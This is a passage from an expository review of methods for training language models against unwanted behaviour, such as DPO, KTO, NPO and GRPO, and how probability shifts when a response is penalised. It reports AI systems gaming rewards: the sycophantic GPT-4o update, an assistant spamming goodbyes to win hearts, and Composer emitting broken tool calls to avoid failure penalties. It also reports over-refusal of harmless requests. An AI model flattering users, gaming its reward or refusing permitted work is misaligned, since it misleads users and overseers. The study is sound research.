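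r(y) = log [P(y | x) / P_ref(y | x)]

where P_ref is the reference model's probability. This number is zero before training and becomes negative if the response gets less likely. The DPO loss is then

−log σ(β r(y_w) − β r(y_l))

The gradient, which *P²-DPO* (2026) derives for models that also take images, raises log P(y_w) and lowers log P(y_l), both with the weight

β σ(β r(y_l) − β r(y_w))

This weight is β/2 at the start and shrinks as the gap between the two responses grows, so a pair the model has already learned has little further effect. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, β controls the distance from the reference model here too. The loss depends only on the gap, so the corrected answer can also become less likely, as long as the flagged one falls further.

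A DPO pair requires a better answer, which a thumbs-down doesn't supply. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, proposed a loss that needs only single responses with the label good or bad. They named it Kahneman-Tversky optimisation after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point and feel losses more strongly. The loss for one example is

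λ_D [1 − σ(β(r(y) − z₀))] for a good response

λ_U [1 − σ(β(z₀ − r(y)))] for a bad response

The reference point z₀ estimates how far the model has drifted from the reference model in general. If training simply makes everything in the good examples more probable, z₀ rises too and the loss hardly improves, so the model has to learn what distinguishes the good responses from others. Developers can adjust the weights λ_D and λ_U to compensate for unequal numbers of good and bad labels, or to put more emphasis on avoiding bad responses, which Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest for problems such as toxicity.

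The push on a bad response is strongest when r(y) equals z₀, as it does at the start of training. It fades as the response becomes very unlikely, as it should, but it also fades if the response becomes much more likely despite its bad label. Ethayarajh and colleagues see a benefit in this, since examples that are hard to learn are often mislabelled, and users' ratings contain many mistakes. They acknowledge that KTO may also ignore hard examples that are labelled correctly. A persistent habit might produce such examples, and a developer who notices it can lower β or train for longer.

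In experiments, KTO matched or beat DPO on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters. The researchers usually split each preference pair into one good and one bad example for KTO, so that both methods had the same data. On a set of school mathematics problems, the same model answered 40.0% correctly when trained with DPO and 53.5% when trained with KTO. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, KTO still outperformed DPO after the researchers discarded up to 90% of the good examples.

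They also tried keeping only one response per prompt, so that no pairs remained. A KTO-trained model then beat reference answers in 63% of comparisons, compared with 60% for DPO, but the margins of error were almost four points either way. This test is the closest to using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, where each rating concerns a different conversation. However, the labels came from a research dataset, and Liu and colleagues' mixed results with KTO on labels from real conversation logs are a reason for caution. The test with unequal numbers also had few good examples and many bad ones, while a company may well have the opposite.

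### Why the push fades in NPO

A developer may have only bad examples. Zhang, Lin and colleagues studied this situation (*Negative Preference Optimization*, 2024) in *machine unlearning*, an attempt to make a model behave as if it had never trained on certain texts. The usual method was gradient ascent, which is the same as He and Glass's backward step. Zhang and colleagues found that on its own it soon caused what they call catastrophic collapse, in which the model's general performance dropped to zero and it wrote gibberish.

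They obtained their own loss, NPO, by leaving the preferred response out of DPO:

(2/β) log(1 + [P(y | x) / P_ref(y | x)]^β)

To compare it with gradient ascent, write q for the ratio P(y | x) / P_ref(y | x). The gradient ascent loss is log P(y | x), so its gradient is simply ∇ log P(y | x), with a weight of 1 whatever the value of q. Differentiating the NPO loss gives the same ∇ log P(y | x), but with the weight

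2q^β / (1 + q^β)

| Response's probability relative to the reference model (q) | Weight in gradient ascent | Weight in NPO, β = 0.1 | Weight in NPO, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (before training) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10⁻² | 1 | 0.77 | 0.02 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 | 0.18 | below 0.001 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 1 | 0.02 | below 0.001 |

A 200-token reply reaches a ratio of about 10⁻²⁰ when the probability of each token falls by only a fifth. At that ratio, NPO with β = 0.1 barely changes the parameters. Gradient ascent still changes them as much as it did at the start, because its weight stays at 1 and ∇ log P(y | x) doesn't shrink. For a single token, the gradient with respect to the token's score is 1 − p, which approaches 1 as the token's probability p approaches zero. Each further step therefore moves the parameters by about the same amount. These steps have almost no effect on how often users see the flagged reply,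 but they increasingly affect everything else that depends on those parameters. As β approaches zero, NPO's weight approaches 1 at every ratio, and the method becomes gradient ascent.

Unlikelihood training also pushes less as the probability falls, but it does so separately for each token. Suppose "you" follows "I hate" with a probability of 0.9. Even after "hate" has become very unlikely, unlikelihood training keeps pushing hard against the harmless word "you". NPO applies one weight to the whole response, so it stops pushing against "you" as well once "hate" is unlikely enough.

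Zhang and colleagues tested NPO on biographies of 200 invented authors, which a model had learned and then had to forget. Earlier methods performed poorly when the model had to forget 10% of the biographies. NPO, combined with ordinary training on the remaining biographies, gave reasonable results even at 50%. Zhang and colleagues also proved, under simplifying assumptions, that NPO moves towards collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent, but not that it never collapses. Forgetting facts about invented people is also a different task from losing a habit such as flattery, which can appear in an answer on any subject.

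In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) come closer to correcting a behaviour. They created models in which training on a harmless behaviour also brings out an unwanted one. They found that unlearning the unwanted behaviour can prevent this, citing Zhang and colleagues for unlearning, but it requires knowing in advance which behaviour to unlearn.

### Reinforcement learning with negative rewards

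He and Glass's criterion c(x, y) amounts to a reward of −1 for a bad response and 0 for any other. Modern reinforcement learning uses the same basic gradient, with c replaced by an *advantage* A, which measures how much better a response scored than expected. The program moves the parameters along

A × ∇ log P(y | x)

so it pushes responses with a negative A down and those with a positive A up. The flagged response itself rarely enters this calculation, so the complaint works through the reward model or other scorer, which has to recognise similar faults in new responses.

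In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common form of the method, an additional network called the value model estimates the expected score. According to *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), a developer therefore has to train both a reward model and a value model. PPO also limits each round of updates. If a token has a negative advantage, PPO stops pushing its probability down once it falls below a set fraction, such as 80%, of its value at the start of the round. Because the next round starts from the lower value, this limit slows the decline but doesn't set a minimum, so developers usually keep the KL penalty as well.

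Negative rewards can also work without a reward model. Ethayarajh and colleagues ran a version of PPO on stored pairs, with a fixed reward of +1 for the preferred response and −1 for the rejected one. It performed as well as DPO on every model except the largest, a 30-billion-parameter model. However, it was sensitive to its settings.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, needs no value model. The chatbot answers the same prompt several times, and the average score of these answers serves as the expected score:

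Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − average of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose the chatbot answers the business-plan prompt eight times, and a scorer gives −1 to flattery and 0 to an honest answer. If two answers flatter, the average score is −0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each flattering answer gets an advantage of −1.73 and each honest one gets +0.58. If seven flatter, each of them gets only −0.38, while the single honest answer gets +2.65. The method therefore relies more on reinforcing the exceptions when a fault is more common.

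If all eight answers flatter, the average is −1 and every difference from it is zero, so all the advantages are zero too. (Programs add a tiny number to the standard deviation to avoid dividing zero by zero.) The group's rewards therefore don't change the model, although every answer was bad. If training includes a KL penalty, only that penalty still has an effect, and it pulls the model towards a reference model that also flatters. He and Glass's update would have lowered the probability of all eight answers, but without indicating a better one.

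Such groups are common when a habit is strong. A chatbot that flatters in 95% of its answers to a prompt will produce eight flattering answers in a row about 66% of the time. A developer can respond by using larger groups, giving partial credit for milder flattery, or starting with supervised fine-tuning on honest answers. Rare faults are also hard to correct this way. If one answer in a thousand is bad, more than 99% of groups of eight contain no bad answer and do nothing to correct the fault.

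### Recent methods and current use

Some newer methods train on the words of a complaint instead of reducing them to a score. In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025), the model learns P(y | x, c), where c is now the written feedback on response y. The flattering answer becomes a correct example of a response that gets the feedback "you ignored the rent". Developers then prompt the model for responses that would deserve praise, collect new feedback on them and repeat the process. This method never trains the model to make a response less likely, so it avoids the runaway of gradient ascent. But it assumes that a model trained mostly on criticism can work out how to write a praiseworthy answer. An older, simpler method of this kind marks each training response with a token for good or bad. It did worse than DPO in Ethayarajh and colleagues' comparison,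 though the difference was statistically significant only for models with at least 13 billion parameters.

Companies rarely publish which loss they apply to complaints. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes a chatbot in production, is an exception. Its developers trained models to predict whether users would continue a conversation or press thumbs-up, but found them unsuitable as direct rewards. For example, the ratio of positive to negative ratings differed between romantic role-play and image generation, so a model could predict ratings from the type of conversation without judging the reply. After a failed experiment, the developers now use the predictions only as additional scores when they rank candidate responses and select the best. This excludes a disliked response without needing a loss function to lower its probability.

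Researchers still use the methods with a reference model. *P²-DPO* applies a form of DPO to hallucinations, and *MR-Align* (2025) builds on KTO to make reasoning models more factual. GRPO and its variants are common in training reasoning models, where a program can often check the answer. Unlikelihood training and CRINGE matter today mainly for the ideas behind them, a push that fades and a comparison with an alternative. DPO applies these ideas to whole responses. The choice of method for a particular correction depends largely on the data the developer has collected.

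| Method | Data it needs | What limits the push on a bad response |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed gradient (gradient ascent) | Bad responses, and in practice ordinary good ones | Nothing in the formula |
| Unlikelihood training | Bad tokens or responses, and good ones | Fades as each token becomes unlikely |
| CRINGE | Bad and good responses; the model supplies alternative tokens | Fades once the bad token scores well below the alternative |
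| DPO | Pairs of a preferred and a rejected response | Fades as the gap between the two grows |
| KTO | Single responses labelled good or bad | Fades as the response moves away from the reference point in either direction |
| NPO | Bad responses only, though good ones help | Fades as the response becomes less likely than in the reference model |
| PPO | New responses, a reward model and a value model | A limit on each round, usually with a KL penalty |
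| GRPO | Several new responses per prompt, with scores | As in PPO; no push at all if all scores are equal |
| Training on written feedback | Responses with written comments | Doesn't push responses down |

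## Where does the probability go when a response is pushed down?

The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt add up to one, so when training makes a flagged response less likely, the total probability of the other responses rises by the same amount. A penalty specifies only what should become rarer, so unless the training data also contain a better answer, the replacement depends on which other responses were already likely. A chatbot that flatters may well replace one flattering response with a slightly different one.

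### A worked example

Suppose a model has only four possible responses to the prompt about the loss-making business plan. It gives the flagged praise with probability 0.50, a close variant of that praise with 0.30, a good, honest answer with 0.15 and an odd, irrelevant one with 0.05. Write sᵢ for the score of response i and pᵢ for its probability. Softmax turns scores into probabilities by

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

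so the log-probability of the flagged response f is

log p_f = s_f − log Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The derivative of the last term with respect to any score sᵢ is exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ), which is pᵢ. The derivative of log p_f is therefore 1 − p_f with respect to the flagged response's own score, and −pᵢ with respect to every other score. A step of size η down this gradient changes the scores as follows:

s_f ← s_f − η(1 − p_f)

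sᵢ ← sᵢ + η pᵢ for every other response

The step raises the score of each remaining response in proportion to how probable it already was. With η = 2, the flagged score falls by 1, while the variant's score rises by 0.6, the good answer's by 0.3 and the odd answer's by 0.1. Softmax then gives new probabilities of about 0.19, 0.55, 0.20 and 0.06, in that order.

The close variant gains about four fifths of the lost probability. It would have gained only three fifths if the other responses had gained in proportion to their earlier probabilities. The table continues the example and shows some alternatives, all with steps of the same size.

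| | Flagged praise | Close variant | Good answer | Odd answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| One step against the flagged praise | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| A second step against the flagged praise | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| A second step against the variant instead | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| From the start, one step against the odd answer | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.10 | below 0.01 |
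| From the start, one step towards the good answer | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.68 | 0.04 |

After two steps, the flagged praise has almost disappeared, but the model still praises the plan 82% of the time, slightly more than before training. The good answer is no more likely overall than it was before. A developer who measured only how often the exact flagged response appeared would think the correction had worked.

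If each response counts as a single choice, the losses that fade, such as NPO and unlikelihood training, multiply all four score changes by the same weight. This slows the shift but doesn't change where the probability goes.

The example gives every response its own score, but a real model computes all its scores from shared parameters, so lowering the score of the flagged praise also lowers the scores of similar responses. In He and Glass's experiments, penalising malicious sentences also made unpenalised variants of them rarer. A close variant could become more or less likely, depending on whether this effect or the one in the example is stronger, and only experiments can determine which.

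### The squeezing effect

In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) call this movement of probability the squeezing effect. For a simple model with a softmax output, they prove that a training step that penalises one response lowers its probability and raises that of the most probable alternative. The probabilities of the other responses tend to fall when one response already dominates or when the penalised response was already unlikely.

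The odd answer in the table illustrates the second case. Its probability is only 0.05, but penalising it raises the probability of the flagged praise by 0.14, with the rest of the increase coming from the variant and the good answer. This matters for training on stored pairs, because their rejected responses often come from people or other models and may be very unlikely for the model in training. A response that a user has just flagged is a better target because the current model produced it, but it can become a bad one if it stays in the dataset after training has made it rare.

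To test this on language models, Ren and Sutherland trained models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters with DPO on 5,000 stored preference pairs. Both the preferred and the rejected responses became less likely, as did rephrasings of each. To find where the probability had gone, the researchers took the most probable token at each position of the preferred response. Their combined log-probability rose, on average, from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. Supervised fine-tuning had raised the log-probability of the preferred response itself only from −130 to −90. The most probable tokens don't necessarily form a good answer, and Ren and Sutherland suggest that this concentration of probability may explain why some models repeat phrases after preference training.

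Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, directly observed close variants of a suppressed answer. They asked a small Llama model what language one of the invented authors from the NPO experiments wrote in. The original answer was that she "typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience". NPO lowered the probability measure for this answer from 0.98 to 0.06, and the model now replied, "She mainly writes in English." By standard measures, which compare wording or the probability of the original text, this was substantial forgetting.

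They also sampled other answers from the original model and tracked their probabilities during training. Under both gradient ascent and NPO, the most likely answers, which were also closest in meaning to the penalised one, first became more likely. Gradient ascent later destroyed the model's fluency, and the model answered one question by repeating "always". NPO was more stable, but the paraphrases stayed likely. This seems to conflict with Ren and Sutherland's finding that rephrasings became less likely, but ChatGPT had written those rephrasings, so the trained model wasn't necessarily likely to give them.

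### When training to refuse causes fewer refusals

DPO can make both responses in a preference pair less likely, even the preferred one. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred responses *likelihood displacement*. This is harmless if the probability goes to equally good answers, but it can also go to answers with the opposite meaning.

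Razin and colleagues first trained models on a single prompt, which asked them to agree or disagree with a statement in one token. When they trained the model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 (averaged over ten runs), and "Yes" became much more likely.

This happens because a model scores each token by taking the inner product of the token's vector with the model's internal state. A DPO step on this pair moves the state along the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never". Suppose for simplicity that each vector is a single number for how negative a word is: 1 for "No", 2 for "Never" and −1 for "Yes". The difference between "No" and "Never" is −1, so training moves the state toward less negative words. A move of −1 lowers the score of "Never" by 2 and that of "No" by 1, and raises that of "Yes" by 1. "No" has gained on "Never",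 as the loss requires, but "Yes" has gained the most.

The same thing happened when they tried to make chatbots safer. They took two models that already refused most unsafe requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and generated two responses to each unsafe prompt. A judge model identified refusals, which always ranked above compliance, and a reward model chose between responses of the same kind. DPO training on these pairs was meant only to encourage refusal, but on the training prompts Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. Refusal rates fell similarly on new prompts.

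For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so training pushed down one refusal in favour of another, much as it had pushed down "Never" in favour of "No". Training separately on pairs of compliant answers also reduced refusals.

To find the harmful pairs in advance, Razin and colleagues devised the CHES score, which stands for centered hidden embedding similarity. Let h₊ be the sum of the model's internal state vectors along the preferred response, and h₋ the same sum for the rejected one. The score is

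CHES = ⟨h₊, h₋⟩ − ‖h₊‖²

where the first term is the inner product of the two sums and the second is the squared length of h₊. Pairs with higher scores lowered the preferred response's probability more. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the damage, so a developer can't find the risky pairs just by comparing their wording. When the researchers kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, using a version that adjusts for length, training no longer reduced refusals and instead made them more common.

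If an answer flagged by a user differs from its replacement in many ways, the chatbot may learn irrelevant differences, such as brevity, along with the correction. But if the model represents the two answers too similarly, training may make both less likely. The safest pairs probably differ clearly in the fault the user reported and little in anything else.

Generating new responses during training doesn't fully solve the problem. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, gave models mathematics questions, sampled eight answers to each and performed one GRPO update at a time. For many questions, the correct answers became only slightly more likely, or even less likely. Wrong answers to these questions were often almost right, or had the right result in the wrong format. GRPO penalises every token of such an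 answer, including the correct steps it shares with good answers. The researchers therefore weakened the penalty on the tokens where it most lowered the probability of correct answers, which improved results on models of up to 3 billion parameters. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) extends the analysis to models that use search tools and again identifies similarity between right and wrong answers as a cause.

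Researchers have also tried to fix DPO itself. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) changes how distance from the reference model is measured in DPO's derivation. The new loss reduced likelihood displacement and remained competitive with DPO on standard benchmarks, but the main evaluation used only one dataset and one model. The paper proves that its condition is necessary for avoiding displacement, but does not prove that it is sufficient.

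### When penalties alone work well

Penalties alone can nevertheless work very well, at least in mathematics. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained two models on 7,500 problems with eight attempts at each, and updated one version of each model only on its wrong answers. These versions often matched models trained with PPO or GRPO. After this training, Qwen3-4B answered 94.0% of problems on a standard test correctly on the first attempt, compared with 93.9% after GRPO.

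Their analysis uses the same softmax calculation as the worked example. A penalty on a wrong token raises the scores of the other tokens in proportion to how likely they already were, so the most likely alternative gains most. This can help in mathematics because a capable model often gives the correct continuation a substantial probability. Training also generates new answers, so if the probability moves to another wrong answer, a later step can penalise that one too. For example, in the fourth row of the table, a step against the variant makes the good answer the most likely, although the flagged praise regains some of the probability it had lost.

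*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) generalises from results like these. It claims that errors are discrete and can be listed, while good answers vary with context, so excluding errors is structurally more efficient than specifying what is good. This is plausible for arithmetic, where a program can detect every wrong result. It is less convincing for flattery, which comes in too many degrees and wordings to list and has no automatic test. If the likeliest alternatives to a flattering answer are milder compliments, penalising that answer will make them more probable, and a scorer that doesn't identify them as flattery won't correct this. Zhu and colleagues themselves describe penalties as refining what a model already knows.

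### Dull replies and damaged fluency

A penalty that covers only part of a fault also produces strange substitutes. As described earlier, He and Glass penalised replies that their chatbot gave too often, such as "I don't know". Li, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Diversifying Neural Dialogue Generation via Negative Distillation*, point out that this misses dull replies that are less frequent. It also misses replies that open with a dull phrase and continue with meaningless words, because the reply as a whole is unusual. When a user complained that a phone kept turning itself off, a chatbot trained to avoid frequent words replied "I see" and continued, "Is not allowed to be a good thing. Birthday. Birthday."

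Their own method, negative distillation, trains a second model to be dull and uses it as a bad example. The researchers measure how many different prompts each reply answers in a set of conversations. "I don't know" answers many, while a good reply usually fits only a few. They then train the second model, called the *negative teacher*, on the half of the conversations whose replies answer the most prompts, so that it can produce a dull reply to any prompt.

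The chatbot learns from all the conversations as usual, but an additional loss penalises each token in proportion to the probability the negative teacher gives it. Other terms push the chatbot's internal states away from the teacher's. These penalties strengthen gradually and then weaken, so that the chatbot learns to form replies before it learns which ones to avoid.

On DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations, the method produced more varied replies with little loss of overlap with human ones:

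| Training | Distinct three-word sequences, as a share of all | Overlap with human replies (BLEU-4) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 5.8% | 0.395 |
| Penalty on frequent replies | 7.6% | 0.183 |
| Penalty on frequent words | 8.8% | 0.187 |
| Negative distillation | 14.5% | 0.388 |

Three annotators also compared replies to 50 prompts. They judged the replies from negative distillation more fluent than those from the penalty on frequent replies in 91.3% of comparisons, and less fluent in 0.7%. The two sets of replies were about equally informative.

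These results somewhat exaggerate the permanent damage. The chatbots in the table always chose the most probable next token, which encouraged long, rambling replies from the penalised models. When the researchers searched for the best complete reply and adjusted for length, the overlap score for the penalty on frequent replies rose from 0.183 to 0.334. Varied replies can also be nonsensical. For example, the chatbot trained with negative distillation answered the complaint about the phone with "he is in the right desk".

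### Refusing harmless requests

When the unwanted behaviour is dangerous advice, the developer usually wants a refusal in its place. The probability taken from the advice can then move to the refusal, but the model can also start refusing harmless requests that resemble the flagged ones. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) attributes this to harmless features of the harmful training prompts, which the model learns to associate with refusing. For example, "inject", "drop" and "execute" are ordinary technical words in questions about databases, but a safety-trained model can treat them as signs of danger.

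The usual precaution is to add harmless requests, paired with helpful answers, to the training data, and the choice of requests makes a large difference. The paper compared general instructions from the public Alpaca collection with harmless requests built around the triggers. In one set-up with Llama 2, training with Alpaca made the model refuse a much larger share of harmless requests. The trigger-based requests kept this share much lower and still improved safety on harmful prompts. General instructions are evidently too unlike the borderline cases to teach the model when not to refuse.

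*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separates safety answers into a refusal statement, such as an opening apology, and an explanation of why the request is harmful, and finds that the refusal statement contributes significantly to refusals of harmless requests. A model can easily learn to give a stock sentence after thousands of different prompts without learning what those prompts have in common. A developer correcting dangerous medical advice would therefore do better to train on specific, safe answers to the reported questions than on one standard refusal. It would also help to add harmless medical questions with full answers.

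### What the remedies cost

A positive target gives the most direct control over what replaces the flagged response. In the last row of the table, one step towards the good answer raises its probability to 0.68 and lowers that of the flagged praise further than a step against the praise did. The unflagged variant also becomes less likely. But someone has to supply a good answer for every prompt, and training on good answers alone can make a model's output less varied. Zhu and colleagues found that a mathematics model trained only on its correct answers did better than the untrained model on the first attempt, but solved fewer problems when both had more than eight attempts. In Deng and colleagues' experiments, removing the penalties from GRPO reduced average performance by 1.3%.

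Combining DPO with ordinary training on the preferred response is a compromise. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, it prevented the fall in refusals, but filtering the pairs raised refusals more. However, the successful filter discarded 95% of the data, and the benefit disappeared when the researchers kept more than about 15%. A company with only a few hundred usable reports can hardly discard that many.

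Ren and Sutherland propose supervised fine-tuning on both the preferred and the rejected responses before DPO. This makes the rejected responses more likely, so penalising them later shifts less probability onto the outputs the model already favours. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT preferred the resulting model's answers to those of a model trained the usual way in 69% of comparisons, and Claude did in 60%. The rejected responses in their data were often reasonable answers. If they were insults or dangerous advice, fine-tuning would teach the model to produce them, and the model would end up worse if DPO failed to undo this.

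A limit on the distance from the reference model also protects the fault, as noted earlier. Training that fully maximises reward minus the KL penalty leads to probabilities proportional to

P_ref(y | x) × exp(R(x, y) / β)

Responses with equal rewards therefore keep their relative proportions. If only the flagged praise in the example has a lower reward, and its probability falls to 0.19, the variant ends at 0.49 and the good answer at 0.24. This avoids the extra concentration on the variant, but the variant is still the most likely response until the scorer penalises it too.

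*Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (2025) reports a test on news articles that shows the trade-off. The original model scored 63.9 on questions about the articles it was supposed to forget and 55.2 on those it should remember. Gradient ascent and NPO on their own reduced both scores to zero. A variant with a KL penalty kept the score on the articles to remember at 44.8, but the score on the articles to forget fell only to 50.2. A model trained without the unwanted articles scored 33.1 on them, so the penalty prevented most of the intended forgetting.

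Mixing in ordinary data also protects abilities, but it requires extra computation and protects only the abilities the data cover. Li, Wang and colleagues tested several methods for removing hazardous knowledge, all with some training to preserve other knowledge. NPO reduced accuracy on the biology questions from 64% to 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, but also lowered a general knowledge score from 58% to 44%. Their own method penalises the model's other confident answers along with the target, to stop probability from moving to paraphrases. It reduced biology accuracy to 26% and lowered the general score only to 54%.

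This works for forgetting a fact because almost any confident answer to the question will contain that fact. But a chatbot's confident answers about a business plan may include honest ones, so a developer who applied the method to flattery would need a reliable judge to decide which answers to penalise.

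## Can learning from users' ratings create new unwanted behaviour?

A company can collect millions of ratings from its chatbot's users without paying anyone. But a thumbs-up records how a user reacted to an answer, and people can react well to an answer that is wrong. The owner of the loss-making business plan may enjoy reading that it is brilliant and press thumbs-up. Training on such ratings can strengthen the flattery that other users report and create faults that the chatbot didn't have before.

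### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI, it flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday 27 April, the company had concluded from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

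OpenAI published a fuller account on 2 May. The update had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback and memory, and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings had probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

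The company called this an early assessment. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, and each may have contributed to the sycophancy. Memory, for example, made it worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence of a broad effect. The account is reasonable evidence that ratings can contribute to flattery in a real product, but it doesn't establish how much they contributed in this case.

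The company didn't publish the weights of its reward signals, so this example uses invented numbers to show how a second signal can weaken the first without outweighing it. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give an honest answer and a flattering one, and β is 0.1. After full training, each answer's probability is again proportional to P_ref × exp(R/β). If the primary signal gives the honest answer 0.3 more reward, that answer becomes e³, or about 20, times as likely as the flattering one, so the chatbot flatters about 5% of the time. Now add a rating signal that gives the flattering answer 0.2 more reward. The honest answer's total reward is still 0.1 higher, but that answer is now only e¹, or about 2.7, times as likely, so the chatbot flatters about 27% of the time, more than five times as often as before.

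OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy specifically. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, although several were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later said this had been the wrong call. Simon Willison (2025) wrote on his blog that the biggest mistake seemed to be trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers.

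An A/B test is also a poor check for flattery, because it relies partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and training had just rewarded the model for good ratings. If users rate flattery highly, a more flattering model will do well in both training and the test.

The company said it would treat personality and similar problems as reasons to block a release, even when A/B results look good, and was adding tests for sycophancy. It also planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This would help if the business owner loses money and comes to regret the chatbot's praise, but a user who never connects the loss with the advice may stay satisfied.

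### How much do people prefer agreement?

The usual explanation for sycophancy is that people prefer answers that agree with them, so a reward model learns to score agreement highly. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes this as exploiting a feature correlated with reward. The feature may be a phrase of agreement, or an elaborate argument for the user's view that leaves out the evidence against it.

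Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, found that people do prefer responses that agree with them, but less strongly than this explanation suggests. They used three collections in which people had chosen between responses, and a language model graded how strongly each response agreed with the user. The share of comparisons in which the preferred response was more agreeable exceeded the share in which it was less agreeable by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers chose the more helpful response, and by 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where users of a public website vote. The difference was only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries. In all three collections, the most common result was that both responses were equally agreeable. Much of the preference was justified, because people favoured agreement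 with correct claims.

Wrong claims are the more important test. When users made wrong claims about moral questions or their relationships with other people, raters' preference for agreement was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena's voters are probably the closest of the three groups to ordinary users pressing thumbs-up. Their preference for agreement rose from 7.8 points for low-stakes claims to 16.3 for high-stakes ones, although in HH-RLHF the preference shrank as the stakes rose. The automatic grader matched human judgements in about 92% of test cases, so gaps of one or two points may mean little.

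Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a model trained on a collection with many correct claims may be rightly rewarded for agreeing with them and still learn a general link between agreement and reward. That would make it more likely to agree with the business owner's mistaken claim.

### Goodbyes and broken tool calls

Training on users' reactions can reinforce flattery, which users like, but it can also reinforce behaviour that merely tends to accompany a good reaction. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, observed the second effect when they trained Meta's AI assistant on "love" reactions, the heart symbols users can attach to a message.

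Users give a heart to only about 0.1% of the assistant's messages. The researchers chose hearts because, of the signals they compared, hearts were most strongly linked to whether new users were still active in their second week. They trained a reward model on a million messages to predict which would get a heart. Across ten versions of the assistant, the model's average predicted score had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate of hearts.

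They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with separate rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts. The versions differed only in the weight on hearts, and each received at least a million prompts from real users.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts received | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
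| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Because hearts are rare, a 28% increase means about three more per 10,000 messages. The smaller gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to about 19%. Safety scores fell by a similar amount in both trained versions. Both also became more cheerful and asked roughly half as many follow-up questions.

In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart, because users often leave one at the end of a pleasant conversation. The reward model learned this association, and the chatbot began closing conversations that users did not want to end. The version with the highest weight on hearts answered gibberish with repeated farewells. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, so a warm reply could score well even if it was false.

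Han and colleagues present the gain of up to 28% as compatible with maintaining helpfulness and safety, which is hard to accept for a version whose helpfulness score fell by 16%. The lower-weight version, in which they saw no repetitive goodbyes, supports their method better.

Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its models on how programmers respond to their output. Its Tab model suggests code while the programmer types. A version trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. These figures imply that programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before but saw fewer useless ones, so making fewer suggestions improved Tab.

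Training on users' behaviour produced a new fault in Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, which Daily Dose of DS dates to March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the company turns users' behaviour into rewards and releases a new version as often as every five hours. Composer reads files and runs commands through tool calls, which must follow a fixed format. The developers originally discarded every training example with an invalid call. Composer then began to produce broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it escape the negative reward for failing. This fits the shift of probability described in the previous section, since training penalised failed attempts but not broken calls. The developers fixed this by treating broken calls as bad examples.

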